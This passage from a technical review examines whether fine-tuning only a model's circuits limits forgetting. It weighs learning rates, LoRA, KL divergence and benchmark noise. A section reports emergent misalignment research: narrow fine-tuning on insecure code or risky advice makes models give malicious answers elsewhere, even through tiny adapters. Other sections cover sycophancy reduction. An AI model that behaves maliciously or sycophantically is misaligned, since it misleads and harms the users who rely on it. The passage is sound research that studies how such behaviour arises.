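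Comparing a circuit with random sets of components is a good way to test whether it explains what the model already does. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposes checking whether removing a circuit harms performance more than removing a random one. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024), which introduced the method that Nur'aini and colleagues adapted, ran a related test of faithfulness on the name-completion task. Its circuit contained 0.4% of the model's nodes, yet it was more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits containing up to about 60% of the nodes. Neither test involves training, so passing them is not evidence that fine-tuning only the circuit would protect other tasks.

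Research on editing and unlearning has also found that locating something in a model is not enough to change it well. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for unlearning methods, cites work by Hase and colleagues showing that success does not causally depend on targeting the parameters that localisation methods select. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers could accurately identify the part of the model they had modified, but its location did not predict which intervention would work better. The paper concludes that localisation is insufficient on its own for choosing what to edit.

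Knockout scores on emotion and topics would be more relevant to forgetting. The sentiment score alone shows only that performance on Indonesian sentiment depends heavily on the circuit. That can be a reason for caution about training the circuit, since a bad update could damage this existing ability.

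## Is the forgetting smaller only because the model changes less?

Training random heads mostly preserved performance on other tasks about as well as training a circuit's heads did, so the choice of heads can't explain much of the difference in forgetting between restricted training and full fine-tuning. A simpler explanation is that restricted training changes the model less. Testing this requires separating three quantities that usually vary together: how many weights training can change, how far those weights move, and how much the model learns.

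### A shared learning rate favours small subsets

Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, divides each weight's recent average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. The size of the gradient mostly cancels, and each trained weight moves by roughly the learning rate η at every step. If n weights each move by η, the model as a whole moves a straight-line distance of

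distance per step = η × √n

In the regional-language experiments, every method used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the circuit in Llama-3.2-1B contained 2.355% of the weights. One step moved the circuit's 29.1 million weights a distance of about 0.27, while one step of full fine-tuning moved all 1.24 billion weights about 1.76. Circuit fine-tuning therefore moved the model only 15% as far per step (√0.02355 ≈ 0.15). It would have needed a learning rate about 6.5 times as high to move the model as far as full fine-tuning did.

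If the model already does a task as well as it can, damage to that task grows with the square of this distance, so a circuit step would do about 2.4% of the damage of a full step. A step on any other 29.1 million weights, including those in randomly chosen heads, would do about the same damage as the circuit step. This could explain why training only circuits or only random heads caused much less forgetting than full fine-tuning in those experiments.

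### Matching the gain reverses the prediction

The calculation above says nothing about how much the model learns. Suppose instead that every method must lower the error on the target task A by the same small amount G. Let g_A be the gradient of A's error over the trained weights. The shortest step that achieves the reduction has length G / ‖g_A‖. If another task B starts at its lowest error, the gradient inner product described earlier is zero, and the damage depends on the curvature h, which measures how sharply B's error rises as the weights move:

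damage to B = ½ × h × G² / ‖g_A‖²

If curvature is the same everywhere, damage is inversely proportional to the squared gradient within the set of trained weights. The squared gradients below are again invented, and the random subset is a tenth of the weights.

| Weights trained | Squared gradient for A | Relative length of step | Relative damage to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 100 | 1 | 1 |
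| Circuit | 40 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Random subset | 10 | 3.2 | 10 |

A small set of weights has to move further to produce the same gain, so by this calculation restricted training does more damage.

The two results are compatible because one compares the methods at the same learning rate and the other compares them at the same gain. At the same learning rate, one Adam step on a random tenth of the weights does about a tenth of the damage of a full step and produces about a tenth of the gain. Matching the full step's gain takes a step ten times as long, which multiplies the damage by 100 and makes it ten times as large as with full fine-tuning.

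The better calculation for an experiment depends on whether full fine-tuning needed to move the weights as far as it did. In the regional-language runs on the 1B model, full fine-tuning moved them about 6.5 times as far per step as circuit training, but its gain on the target task was less than one percentage point larger. Most of the extra movement was probably unnecessary, and a lower learning rate or an earlier stop might have avoided much of the damage.

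The fixed-gain calculation could also be wrong, because it assumes that the gain grows in proportion to the step, that training takes the shortest route, and that B's error curves equally in every direction. If the last assumption is false, the choice of circuit could matter. The circuit in the table would match full fine-tuning if B's curvature along the circuit's step were 40% of its curvature along the full step, and would do better if the figure were lower. A random subset would need 10%, and there is no reason to expect curvature that low along a step in randomly chosen weights.

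### LoRA and full fine-tuning with tuned rates

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning after searching for a good learning rate for each. They trained Llama-2-7B on code or mathematics, using LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. On question-and-answer data, the best LoRA rates were 10 to 20 times the best rates for full fine-tuning. LoRA was also more sensitive to the learning rate. No other LoRA rate they tried came within 10% of the best score, while two or three other rates did for full fine-tuning.

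The regional-language experiments gave both methods the same learning rate, which probably undertrained LoRA. That may be why LoRA gained only half a point on the target task in Llama-3.2-1B.

Biderman and colleagues measured learning with HumanEval for code and GSM8K for mathematics. They measured retention as the average accuracy on three tests of common sense and school science.

| Training data | Method | Amount of training | Target score | Retention score |
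|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code questions | Full | 4 passes | 47.0 | 51.2 |
| | Full | 8 passes | 49.7 | 44.6 |
| | LoRA, rank 256 | 4 passes | 49.8 | 63.1 |
| Mathematics questions | Full | 2 passes | 64.1 | 59.9 |
| | LoRA, rank 256 | 4 passes | 62.5 | 59.9 |
| Mathematical web pages | Full | 20 billion tokens | 29.3 | 61.8 |
| | LoRA, rank 256 | 20 billion tokens | 20.2 | 61.6 |

On code, LoRA matched full fine-tuning's score, and its retention score was 18.5 points higher, so it did not forget less merely because it had learned less. In mathematics, the two methods had about the same retention, and full fine-tuning learned more. Learning less is a serious confounder for low-rank LoRA. After four passes through the code data, rank-16 LoRA had a retention score of 65.2 but scored only 35.8 on HumanEval.

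The learning-rate search selected for the best target score. A lower rate might have given either method a better balance between learning and forgetting, so these figures don't establish the best trade-off each can achieve.

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) also compared LoRA and full fine-tuning at equivalent accuracy, training RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on six classification tasks. LoRA did less damage to the model's ability to predict text like its original training data. But when they varied LoRA's learning rate on one of the tasks, the runs at high rates forgot more than full fine-tuning did. And when they trained the model on six tasks in turn, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next task, full fine-tuning retained earlier tasks better than LoRA, the opposite of the BERT-base result described earlier.

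Two studies that measured only target performance show how much an untuned learning rate can distort a comparison. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. At rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by two to three points. A later search for better rates for one of the models showed that the original rate had lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2, a difference large enough to account for the whole gap. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compared ten versions of LoRA and found that they peaked at similar accuracy once each had a suitable rate, although one version needed rates more than ten times lower than standard LoRA's.

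### Equal-sized changes can do unequal damage

The size of an update can strongly affect how much a model forgets. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024) analysed a simplified attention model and found signs of a threshold in the size of the weight change that separates forgetting from no forgetting. But experiments on real models suggest that two changes of similar size can have very different effects.

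Shuttleworth and colleagues split each weight matrix into singular directions, each with a strength that indicates how much it contributes. They call strong directions unlike any in the original matrix intruder dimensions. LoRA often added these, but full fine-tuning almost never did. In the learning-rate experiment, models with more intruder dimensions had forgotten more (a rank correlation of 0.97), but their number had no clear relationship with target accuracy.

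They then took a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics and reduced the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 30% of its strength. This removed a third of the forgetting and lowered target accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening an original direction of similar strength made forgetting worse. Forgetting therefore depends on the direction of a change as well as its size, at least for LoRA updates.

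In *Least but not Last*, Quercia, Bangun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an ImageNet classifier on a new set of images, training 32 neighbouring singular directions in each matrix. They varied which directions they trained but kept the number of trained parameters fixed. Training the strongest or weakest directions caused more forgetting than training those in the middle, while accuracy on the new images reached a similar maximum. Where a model is trained can therefore affect how much it forgets, even when the number of trained parameters and the gain on the new task are about the same.

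Quercia and colleagues also deleted each direction separately. Deleting the strongest direction did the most damage, and the damage declined steadily towards the weakest, so deletion did not predict that training the weakest directions would cause so much forgetting. Training the weakest directions had also altered the strongest one, as training the strongest directions had, even though the method was not training the strongest one at the time. These directions cut across attention heads and are not circuits, but a knockout test of a circuit could also fail to predict how much forgetting training it would cause.

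The intermediate directions also changed the model's internal outputs less. Training in the right place may let a model learn a task while changing less, so location and amount of change are not always competing explanations.

### Reducing forgetting through the learning rate alone

If full fine-tuning causes forgetting because it changes the model too much, a better learning rate, most simply a lower one, should reduce forgetting even when every weight can change. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on the models' own correct answers. A rate of 10⁻⁵ caused less forgetting than 10⁻⁴ but did not reach the same target score, even with ten passes through the data instead of two.

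Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, changed the rate during training instead. They proved that, under certain smoothness assumptions, the increase in error on old tasks from one small step of plain gradient descent is at most a constant times η√L, where L is the model's current error on the training batch. Their method, FINCH, therefore sets

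η = η_base / √L̄

where L̄ is a running average of the error and η_base is a constant chosen by search. They also cap the rate at 5 × 10⁻⁵. Training starts slowly, while the new material is unfamiliar and the error is high, and speeds up as the model learns.

They tested this on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B with three kinds of target: facts about fictional authors, chemistry questions, and instructions in Galician. The table shows results for the fictional authors. The last column is the average change on four general tests of common sense, knowledge and instruction-following.

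| Model | Training | Target accuracy | Average change on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 53.5 | – |
| | Full, standard schedule | 83.5 | −9.6 |
| | Full, low rate | 65.8 | −1.5 |
| | LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 |
| | Full, FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 52.8 | – |
| | Full, standard schedule | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| | Full, low rate | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| | LoRA | 82.0 | −5.3 |
| | Full, FINCH | 84.3 | −1.2 |

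FINCH retained about as much as the low-rate runs and learned as much as the standard ones. The average losses, summed over both models and all three targets, fell from 61.9 points to 3.9. This is strong evidence that much of the forgetting in ordinary full fine-tuning comes from how the weights are trained rather than how many can change. Even with FINCH, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, fell by 2.6 points, compared with 13.9 under the standard schedule.

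The proof only partly explains the result, because the experiments used AdamW, a version of Adam that mostly cancels the size of the gradient. When Prashant and colleagues capped the gradient's overall size at a hundredth of the usual limit, the average loss on Qwen3-4B shrank only from 9.6 points to 8.3. Adam had probably scaled the smaller gradients back up, which fits the earlier calculation.

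The LoRA baseline may be weaker than it looks. The two lowest LoRA learning rates in the search were 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻³, while Biderman and colleagues found that the best rates often lay between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁴. High rates can make LoRA forget more, so a lower rate might have reduced forgetting. Prashant and colleagues also chose the standard and LoRA models by target accuracy alone, which favours longer or more aggressive training. They did not test circuit-restricted training, so it is unknown whether a circuit would add any protection to a schedule like this one.

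### KL divergence as a measure of change

Distance between weights is only one way to measure how much a model has changed. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for the measure that best predicts forgetting. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates supplied answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it generates its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones. At the same accuracy on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten less.

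To run enough experiments, they used a small network that classified images of clothing and handwritten digits. The new task was to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different sets of answers could achieve perfect accuracy. They trained about 500 versions with each method and measured how much accuracy each lost on clothing. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a curve fitted to each measure explains.

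| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task | 0.96 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |
| Squared weight changes, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Sum of absolute changes in activations | 0.52 |

Measuring KL divergence on the new task requires no data from old tasks. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, the R² was 0.71.

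Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the relationship by intervention. For each digit, they calculated the correct answers that would change the original network's predictions least, then used those as labels for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting networks forgot even less than those trained with reinforcement learning. This makes it more likely that the change in outputs causes forgetting, although the researchers say they don't know the mechanism.

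These results weaken the Adam calculation as a full explanation, because it predicts how far the weights move, and that distance predicted forgetting poorly in the small network. In the sycophancy study, pinpoint tuning had a much smaller KL divergence, which fits the view that it forgot less because it changed the outputs less. However, the study measured that divergence on web text instead of prompts from the target task. Attributing the reduced forgetting to the choice of heads would also require knowing the KL divergence for random heads at a similar target score.

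*Retaining by Doing* also found that reinforcement learning forgets less, and traced the advantage to training on answers from the current model. Removing an explicit penalty on KL divergence made little difference, except for Llama models learning to follow instructions. Training only on answers from the original model did not prevent forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced it substantially.

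Self-written solutions may therefore only partly explain why unmasked training in *Constructive Circuit Amplification* caused so little forgetting. The short runs and single-token targets may have mattered more.

### When KL and circuit preservation disagree

Rojas Nunez and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with supervised fine-tuning, then continued training it with reinforcement learning. They found that the model retained more after the reinforcement learning stage than after the supervised stage, despite a larger KL divergence. They suggest that forgetting depends on how much of the model's internal circuitry survives, which may not be visible in its outputs.

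To measure this, they searched for a circuit in the original model and again in each fine-tuned one, then counted how many of the original 297 heads reappeared. In the runs with the highest science scores, supervised fine-tuning kept 63.5% of the heads after one pass and 59.0% after two, while reinforcement learning kept 69.8% after one and 72.5% after two. The methods were much closer at low science scores, so a comparison of circuit damage also has to account for how much each model has learned.

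Some of this overlap would occur by chance, because the circuits contain about half of the model's 576 heads. In the main comparison, the circuit after supervised fine-tuning had about 265 heads and included 52% of the original ones. A random set of that size would include 46%. After reinforcement learning, the circuit had about 296 heads and included 68% of the original ones, compared with 51% expected by chance. Reinforcement learning still preserves clearly more of the original circuit, but the circuit after supervised fine-tuning overlaps with the original only slightly more than a random set would.

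The link to forgetting is also indirect. The circuit was for answering science questions, the target task, while the retention tests covered other abilities such as common sense and programming. A preserved science circuit doesn't show that fine-tuning also preserved the parts of the model needed for those tests.

The result also contradicts Shenfeld and colleagues less directly than it might seem, because they measured KL divergence on prompts from the new task, while Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on prompts from the retention tests. Rojas Nunez and colleagues studied one model and give no KL or benchmark figures, so it is hard to judge how large the disagreement was. Their result is a good reason to measure more than KL, but not strong evidence that circuit preservation predicts forgetting better than KL does.

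### Comparing retention at equal gain

A fair test of circuit-restricted training would compare it with full fine-tuning, LoRA and several random sets of the same size. For each method, researchers would:

1. Train models at a wide range of learning rates and for different lengths of time, making sure that the best rate is not at the edge of the range.
2. Score each model on the target task and on the retention tests.
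3. Plot retention against target gain, and keep the models that no other model from the same method beats on both.
4. Compare the resulting curves at the same target gain, repeating the runs with different random seeds.

Shenfeld and colleagues did this for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For supervised fine-tuning of the language model, they tried five learning rates, two schedules, four batch sizes and one or two passes through the data. They kept the models within two accuracy points of the best trade-off and fitted a curve through them. Varying a penalty on weight changes can also produce such a curve. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) added a penalty to LoRA for changing weights that mattered to earlier tasks. This improved retention by about four points over ordinary LoRA. Stronger penalties reduced forgetting further but made learning slower or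 less complete.

Keeping only the best models favors methods with more runs, since some runs will do well by luck. Each method should get a similar number of runs, and researchers should select models on one set of questions and report results on another. The curves also need to overlap, because if one method never gains 20 points, its retention can't be compared with another method's at that level.

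None of the circuit studies described so far reports such curves for all four methods. If full fine-tuning's curve matched the circuit's once the settings were tuned, the large gaps in the 2024 studies would probably be due to poor settings. Only a circuit curve above the random sets' curves would show that choosing the right components protects other tasks.

If tuning a circuit causes less forgetting than tuning a random set of components, plotting retention against KL divergence on the target task would help explain why. If circuits and random sets fell on the same line, tuning the circuit would reduce forgetting by letting the model learn the task with a smaller change in its outputs. If circuits retained more at the same KL divergence, their location in the model would reduce forgetting in some other way.

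## Can the benchmarks used detect the damage?

Comparing methods at equal gain works only if the retention scores are accurate enough to tell them apart. The benchmarks in the circuit studies can detect the damage from full fine-tuning, which often lowered scores by ten points or more. But most differences between circuits, random heads and LoRA are only a few points, and many are too small to distinguish from chance. A score can also stay steady while the model's behaviour changes seriously in ways the benchmark doesn't test.

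### Sampling error on small benchmarks

HumanEval, the programming test in the sycophancy study, has 164 problems. Llama-2-7B solved 27 of them (16.5%) before pinpoint tuning and 29 (17.7%) after, so the 1.22-point gain that Chen and colleagues report is a difference of two problems.

Another set of 164 problems would have given a somewhat different score. For n independent problems and an accuracy of p, the typical size of this sampling error is

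standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

which is 2.9 points for the original model. If the two models had answered different sets of problems, the standard error of the difference between them would be 4.2 points.

Both models answered the same problems, so a paired test is sharper. Much of the sampling error comes from getting an unusually easy or hard set, which affects both models alike. A paired test ignores the problems that both models got right or both got wrong. If training gains the model c problems and loses it b, then

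change = (c − b) / n

standard error ≈ √(b + c) / n

With six problems gained and four lost, the change is 1.2 points, with a standard error of 1.9. No other split would make a net gain of two problems convincing. Even with two gained and none lost, if gains and losses were equally likely, both changes would go in the same direction half the time.

The benchmark can detect the damage from full fine-tuning, which cut the number of problems Llama-2-7B solved from 27 to four. Even if none of those four were among the original 27, the standard error of the change would be 3.4 points, less than a quarter of the 14-point drop.

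*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired comparisons of this kind. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) adds that averaging several answers to each question can reduce the error further. For a 164-question test, it gives the standard error of a paired comparison as about four points with one answer per question and one to two points with averaging.

In the regional-language experiments, Nur'aini and colleagues used 400 questions per test, which gives a standard error of 2.3 points at 70% accuracy. In the smaller model, random heads beat the circuit on Indonesian sentiment by 0.8 points, or about three questions, which is too few to show a real difference. The circuit's lead of 4.1 points on emotion is about 16 questions. If one model was right and the other wrong on 60 of the 400, the standard error of that lead would be 1.9 points, or about half the lead. With 120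 such questions, it would be 2.7 points, and the lead would be much less convincing.

Each of these scores is an average over 64 runs, which smooths out differences between runs. But all 64 models answered the same 400 Indonesian questions. If those questions happened to favour the circuit, they would do so whichever language the model had trained on, so the circuit's lead in all four languages is weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

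### Variation between training runs

A paired test can establish that two particular models differ. Comparing two training methods also requires knowing how much the results vary when researchers repeat the training with a different random seed. If s is the standard deviation of the difference between methods from one seed to the next, and S is the number of seeds, then

total error² = (error from the questions)² + s² / S

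Prakash and colleagues report how much scores vary between seeds for their target task, GSM-Symbolic, but not for the off-task tests. In Gemma-2-9B, three masked runs averaged 88.1% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and three unmasked runs averaged 87.5% with a standard deviation of 1.0. Variation between seeds alone gives the 0.6-point difference a standard error of about one point. If the off-task scores vary as much, most of the reported changes, which are below one point, could be noise. The four-point loss on TriviaQA after unmasked training with prefix examples is more likely to be real.

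Similar questions increase the standard error. The 2,000 problems in the GSM-Symbolic test set are 20 versions each of 100 templates, and a model that misunderstands a template may fail all 20. At 80% accuracy, the standard error would be 0.9 points if all the problems were independent, and 4.0 points if the model always got all 20 versions of a template right or all 20 wrong. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, standard errors that account for such grouping can be more than three times as large as the usual ones.

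A non-significant drop also doesn't show that nothing was lost. In the example with six problems gained and four lost, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 5.0. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests instead. Researchers decide in advance how large a change counts as negligible and report no change only if the data rule out anything larger.

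Ruling out a small loss takes far more questions than HumanEval has. Suppose the two models disagree on 6% of questions and the fine-tuned model has lost nothing. Researchers would then need about 3,700 questions to have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of more than one percentage point.

### Choosing tests that could reveal damage

An average over benchmarks can rise even when scores on some of them fall. In the 1B model, fine-tuning only the circuit lowered the Indonesian sentiment score by 4.0 points and the emotion score by 1.1, but raised topic classification by 18, so the average of the three rose by 4.3. Fine-tuning random heads instead raised the average by 1.6 points, although the emotion score fell by five.

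A benchmark can miss damage if few of its questions depend on the trained components. If a tenth of the questions do and accuracy on those falls by 20 points, the overall score falls by only two, which is less than one standard error on a typical 400-question test. Humanities questions are therefore a poor test of the effects of training the arithmetic heads, because accuracy on them hardly fell when researchers knocked those heads out.

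The most sensitive tests of retention are tasks known to use the trained components. Researchers can find them before training by knocking out those components in the original model and seeing which of many tasks' scores drop most. For arithmetic heads, these might include questions about dates and quantities, and for sycophancy heads, tests of lying. A few tasks that the knockout doesn't affect are also useful, because if scores on those fall after training, the damage is not confined to tasks that relied on the trained components.

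A benchmark can also detect damage only if the original model scores well above chance on it. Llama-3.2-3B scored 20% on topic classification before training, and guessing among the seven labels would give 14%. Even if training damaged its knowledge of topics, the score could hardly fall further unless the model gave invalid answers.

Selecting tests by knockout will miss some damage, because a head that contributes nothing to translation before fine-tuning could interfere with it afterward. A broader measure, such as KL divergence on varied prompts, can detect changes like this.

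### Lost ability or a changed answer format

After full fine-tuning on sentiment, the 3B model scored 5.0% on topics and 1.0% on emotions. Nur'aini and colleagues let the model write up to five tokens and used a program to search them for a permitted label. Guessing among the five emotions would be right 20% of the time. If the model's valid answers were at least as accurate as guesses, at most about 5% of its answers were valid emotion labels. The same calculation gives at most 35% for topics.

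Many of the other answers were plausibly sentiment labels, given how the prompts are worded. The sentiment prompt is an instruction to classify the sentiment of a text, reply with exactly one word and not explain. The topic prompt is almost the same, apart from the word "topic" and a different list of labels. A model trained repeatedly to answer the first prompt with "positive", "negative" or "neutral" could easily answer the second in the same way.

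The jump in topic accuracy after circuit training supports this reading. Sentiment labels contain no information about topics, so the 3B model must already have been able to recognise them. The case for a change of format is weaker for the smaller model. Its topic score of 12.2% after full fine-tuning is close to chance, and its much higher perplexity indicates broader damage.

Researchers could distinguish lost ability from a changed format in several ways:

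- **Count the raw answers.** If most of the wrong ones are sentiment labels, the model has changed how it answers, whether or not it can still recognise topics.
- **Compare only the permitted labels.** Taking the topic label to which the model gives the highest probability removes invalid answers from the score. Nur'aini and colleagues already score their knockout tests in this way.
- **Use few-shot prompting.** Researchers put a few solved topic questions in the prompt. If accuracy returns to what the original model achieves with the same examples, the ability has survived.
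- **Retrain briefly.** A few examples from another classification task can restore the habit of choosing from the listed labels without teaching the model anything about topics. If the topic score recovers, the model had not lost the ability.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, introduced the term "spurious forgetting" for a drop in performance that doesn't reflect lost knowledge. They found that the first steps of training on a new task can disrupt how a model applies its knowledge to an old one. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) traces such drops to the first few tokens of the answer and argues that retraining only the output layers can reverse them.

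In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then on new biographies that overlapped only with B. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new facts continued, and then slowly declined. The later training did not include A, so the facts that returned must still have been stored in the model when recall collapsed.

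They explain the collapse with a simplified network, using much the same algebra as for the leak between tasks described earlier. The inputs for all facts share a common part, so learning the new facts pushes the internal states for the old ones in the same direction, towards the kinds of answer the new facts have. Even at the lowest point, the correct answer for most facts in A still ranked first among the answers used in A. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored recall of old facts. The later decline came from changes specific to individual facts, which are harder to reverse.

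A retention score can depend heavily on when researchers measure it, because retention can collapse during training and later recover. Two methods that learn at different speeds might be at different stages of this process after the same number of steps, and the one that looks more destructive could be about to recover. Measuring retention throughout training would avoid mistaking a temporary collapse for permanent loss.

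### Emergent misalignment from very small adapters

Capability benchmarks can also miss changes in how a model behaves. In emergent misalignment, for example, fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. If the number of trained weights limited off-task effects, training very few weights should prevent emergent misalignment.

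It doesn't always. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work by Turner, Soligo and their colleagues showing that the effect persists with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest possible. At rank 1, B is one column and A is one row, so for an input x the adapter adds

change in output = B (A · x)

It can push the output only along one direction, B, but it does so for every prompt whose input overlaps with A.

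Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect by training one such adapter for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. An adapter on one of this model's MLP matrices would have about 19,000 parameters, roughly a millionth of the model's total. But the researchers multiplied the adapter's output by 256, so the change to the model was not necessarily small. They asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each and had another model score the answers for alignment and coherence. The share of misaligned answers rose sharply soon after training began.

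*emergent misalignment on a budget* describes training LoRA adapters on insecure code, each in a single layer of the 64-layer Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Emergent misalignment was strong at layers 21 and 41, moderate at layer 31 and almost absent at layer 51. This suggests that the choice of layer can also limit spillover, even when the number of trained parameters is the same. But the comparison doesn't show that the layer-51 adapter learned to write insecure code as well as the others did, and every adapter made the model less coherent.

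Very small adapters may have less effect than slightly larger ones. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, tested 18 LoRA ranks from 2 to 512 on the same model, with three seeds each. Misalignment was low at the smallest ranks, peaked at about 2% near rank 50 and then fell. Cundy suggests that a model can't easily learn a new skill through a constrained update, so training amplifies a general persona the model already has. If so, restricting training could sometimes increase spillover, but the evidence is weak because most of the effect came from two questions.

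A few attention heads can account for much of such a broad change. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, using LoRA throughout the model. For each version, they found the five heads that contributed most to an internal direction associated with misalignment. Three of the five were the same in all three versions. They then replaced the outputs of each version's five heads with those from the original model and measured the percentage of misaligned answers.

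| Training data | No replacement | Five selected heads | Five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Finance | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The figures for random heads are averages over ten sets drawn from the same layers. Each percentage comes from 144 answers to only nine prompts, so Haseeb and Tahir calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts. The selected heads still did significantly better than the random ones in all three versions. The selected heads changed while the whole model was being trained, so the result doesn't show what training only those five would do, but it does indicate that a change confined to a few heads could affect a model's behaviour on many subjects.

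The choice of internal direction may matter more than the number of weights. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing one small set of directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing an equal number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Removing the same small set from the weight gradients instead of the activations made no difference. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which constrains selected features in layer 20, misalignment returned with longer training even when layers 21 to 32 were frozen.

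*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* offers a reason why the change spreads. A model can learn to give bad advice in just one area if its training includes a penalty on KL divergence. But general misalignment fits the training data better and is more stable, so training without the penalty tends to produce it.

These results are evidence against the idea that training only a few parameters automatically limits off-task effects. They are weaker evidence about circuit-restricted fine-tuning, because none of these experiments trained only a circuit and the data was deliberately harmful. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) studied 12 open models and found that the effect appears late in training, after the model has nearly finished learning the target task, and that stopping earlier often prevented it.

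Rao and colleagues found that training on safe financial advice seemed to reverse the misalignment within 40 examples, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of this rapid recovery disappeared. The same problem can affect tests that use brief retraining to measure forgetting, so the retraining examples should match the original ones in length and style.

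Even a safety benchmark can miss emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues saw no strong sign of it on StrongReject, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, because the change appeared mainly in answers to harmless questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that emergent misalignment also varies widely from one question to another, so a short list of questions could easily understate it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compares each harmful fine-tune with a matched harmless one and measures capability and coherence alongside misalignment. This design would also suit circuit-restricted training because it separates the effect of the training content from the effect of fine-tuning those components at all.

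## What limits damage when components are shared?

Circuits for different tasks overlap too much for a developer to avoid shared components, so researchers have looked for safer ways to train them. Some train smaller units, or choose the weights that other tasks need least. Others restrict the direction in which the weights can move, or predict which components the trained model will use. None of these studies measured, in their main experiments, how well training a random selection of the same size would preserve other abilities. A simpler approach is to mix in training data from other tasks, which doesn't require finding a circuit.

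### Training smaller units

Knockout tests suggest that MLP neurons are more specific to one task than whole heads or MLP layers, so training only neurons might disturb other tasks less. O'Brien and colleagues tried this on sycophancy. They used sparse autoencoders to turn the activations of selected MLP layers into features, then trained a linear probe on a weighted sum of those features to tell sycophantic answers from neutral ones. They translated the probe's weights back into the model's coordinates and kept the largest weights, which together made up 20% of the total absolute weight. This selected 3.2% of the coordinates in Gemma-2-2B and 2.8% in Gemma-2-9B.

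The units that O'Brien and colleagues call neurons are dimensions of the residual stream, each matching one entry in the translated vector. For each selected dimension, they train all the weights that carry it into the MLP and all those that write the MLP's output back to it. These weights connect to every neuron in the layer, so evidence that individual neurons are task-specific gives little reason to expect this method to avoid harming other tasks.

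The table shows how often each model chose the answer that agreed with the user's stated opinion, with pinpoint tuning for comparison.

| Model | Training | Language research | Politics | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 91.3 | 50.2 | 90.4 |
| | Pinpoint | 89.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 |
| | Neuron-level | 50.0 | 79.6 | 50.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 98.6 | 74.2 | 98.7 |
| | Pinpoint | 98.7 | 74.0 | 99.3 |
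| | Neuron-level | 83.4 | 86.1 | 60.8 |

Neuron-level training reduced sycophancy on two subjects but increased it on politics, by 29 points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger. Even the improvements in the smaller model are hard to interpret, because a model that always picked the first option would score 50% if the agreeing answer came first half the time.

The comparison with pinpoint tuning is also confounded because the two methods used different training data and the neuron-level method added a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. That penalty could limit off-task effects regardless of which weights were trained. The closest thing to a control is a second set of neurons, selected with a probe on the raw activations of the same layers. Training this set gave broadly similar results, with lower sycophancy than the main method on some tests and higher on others. The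 experiment included no random set of neurons and no test of general ability, so it can't show that training smaller units reduces forgetting.

### Training the weights that other tasks need least

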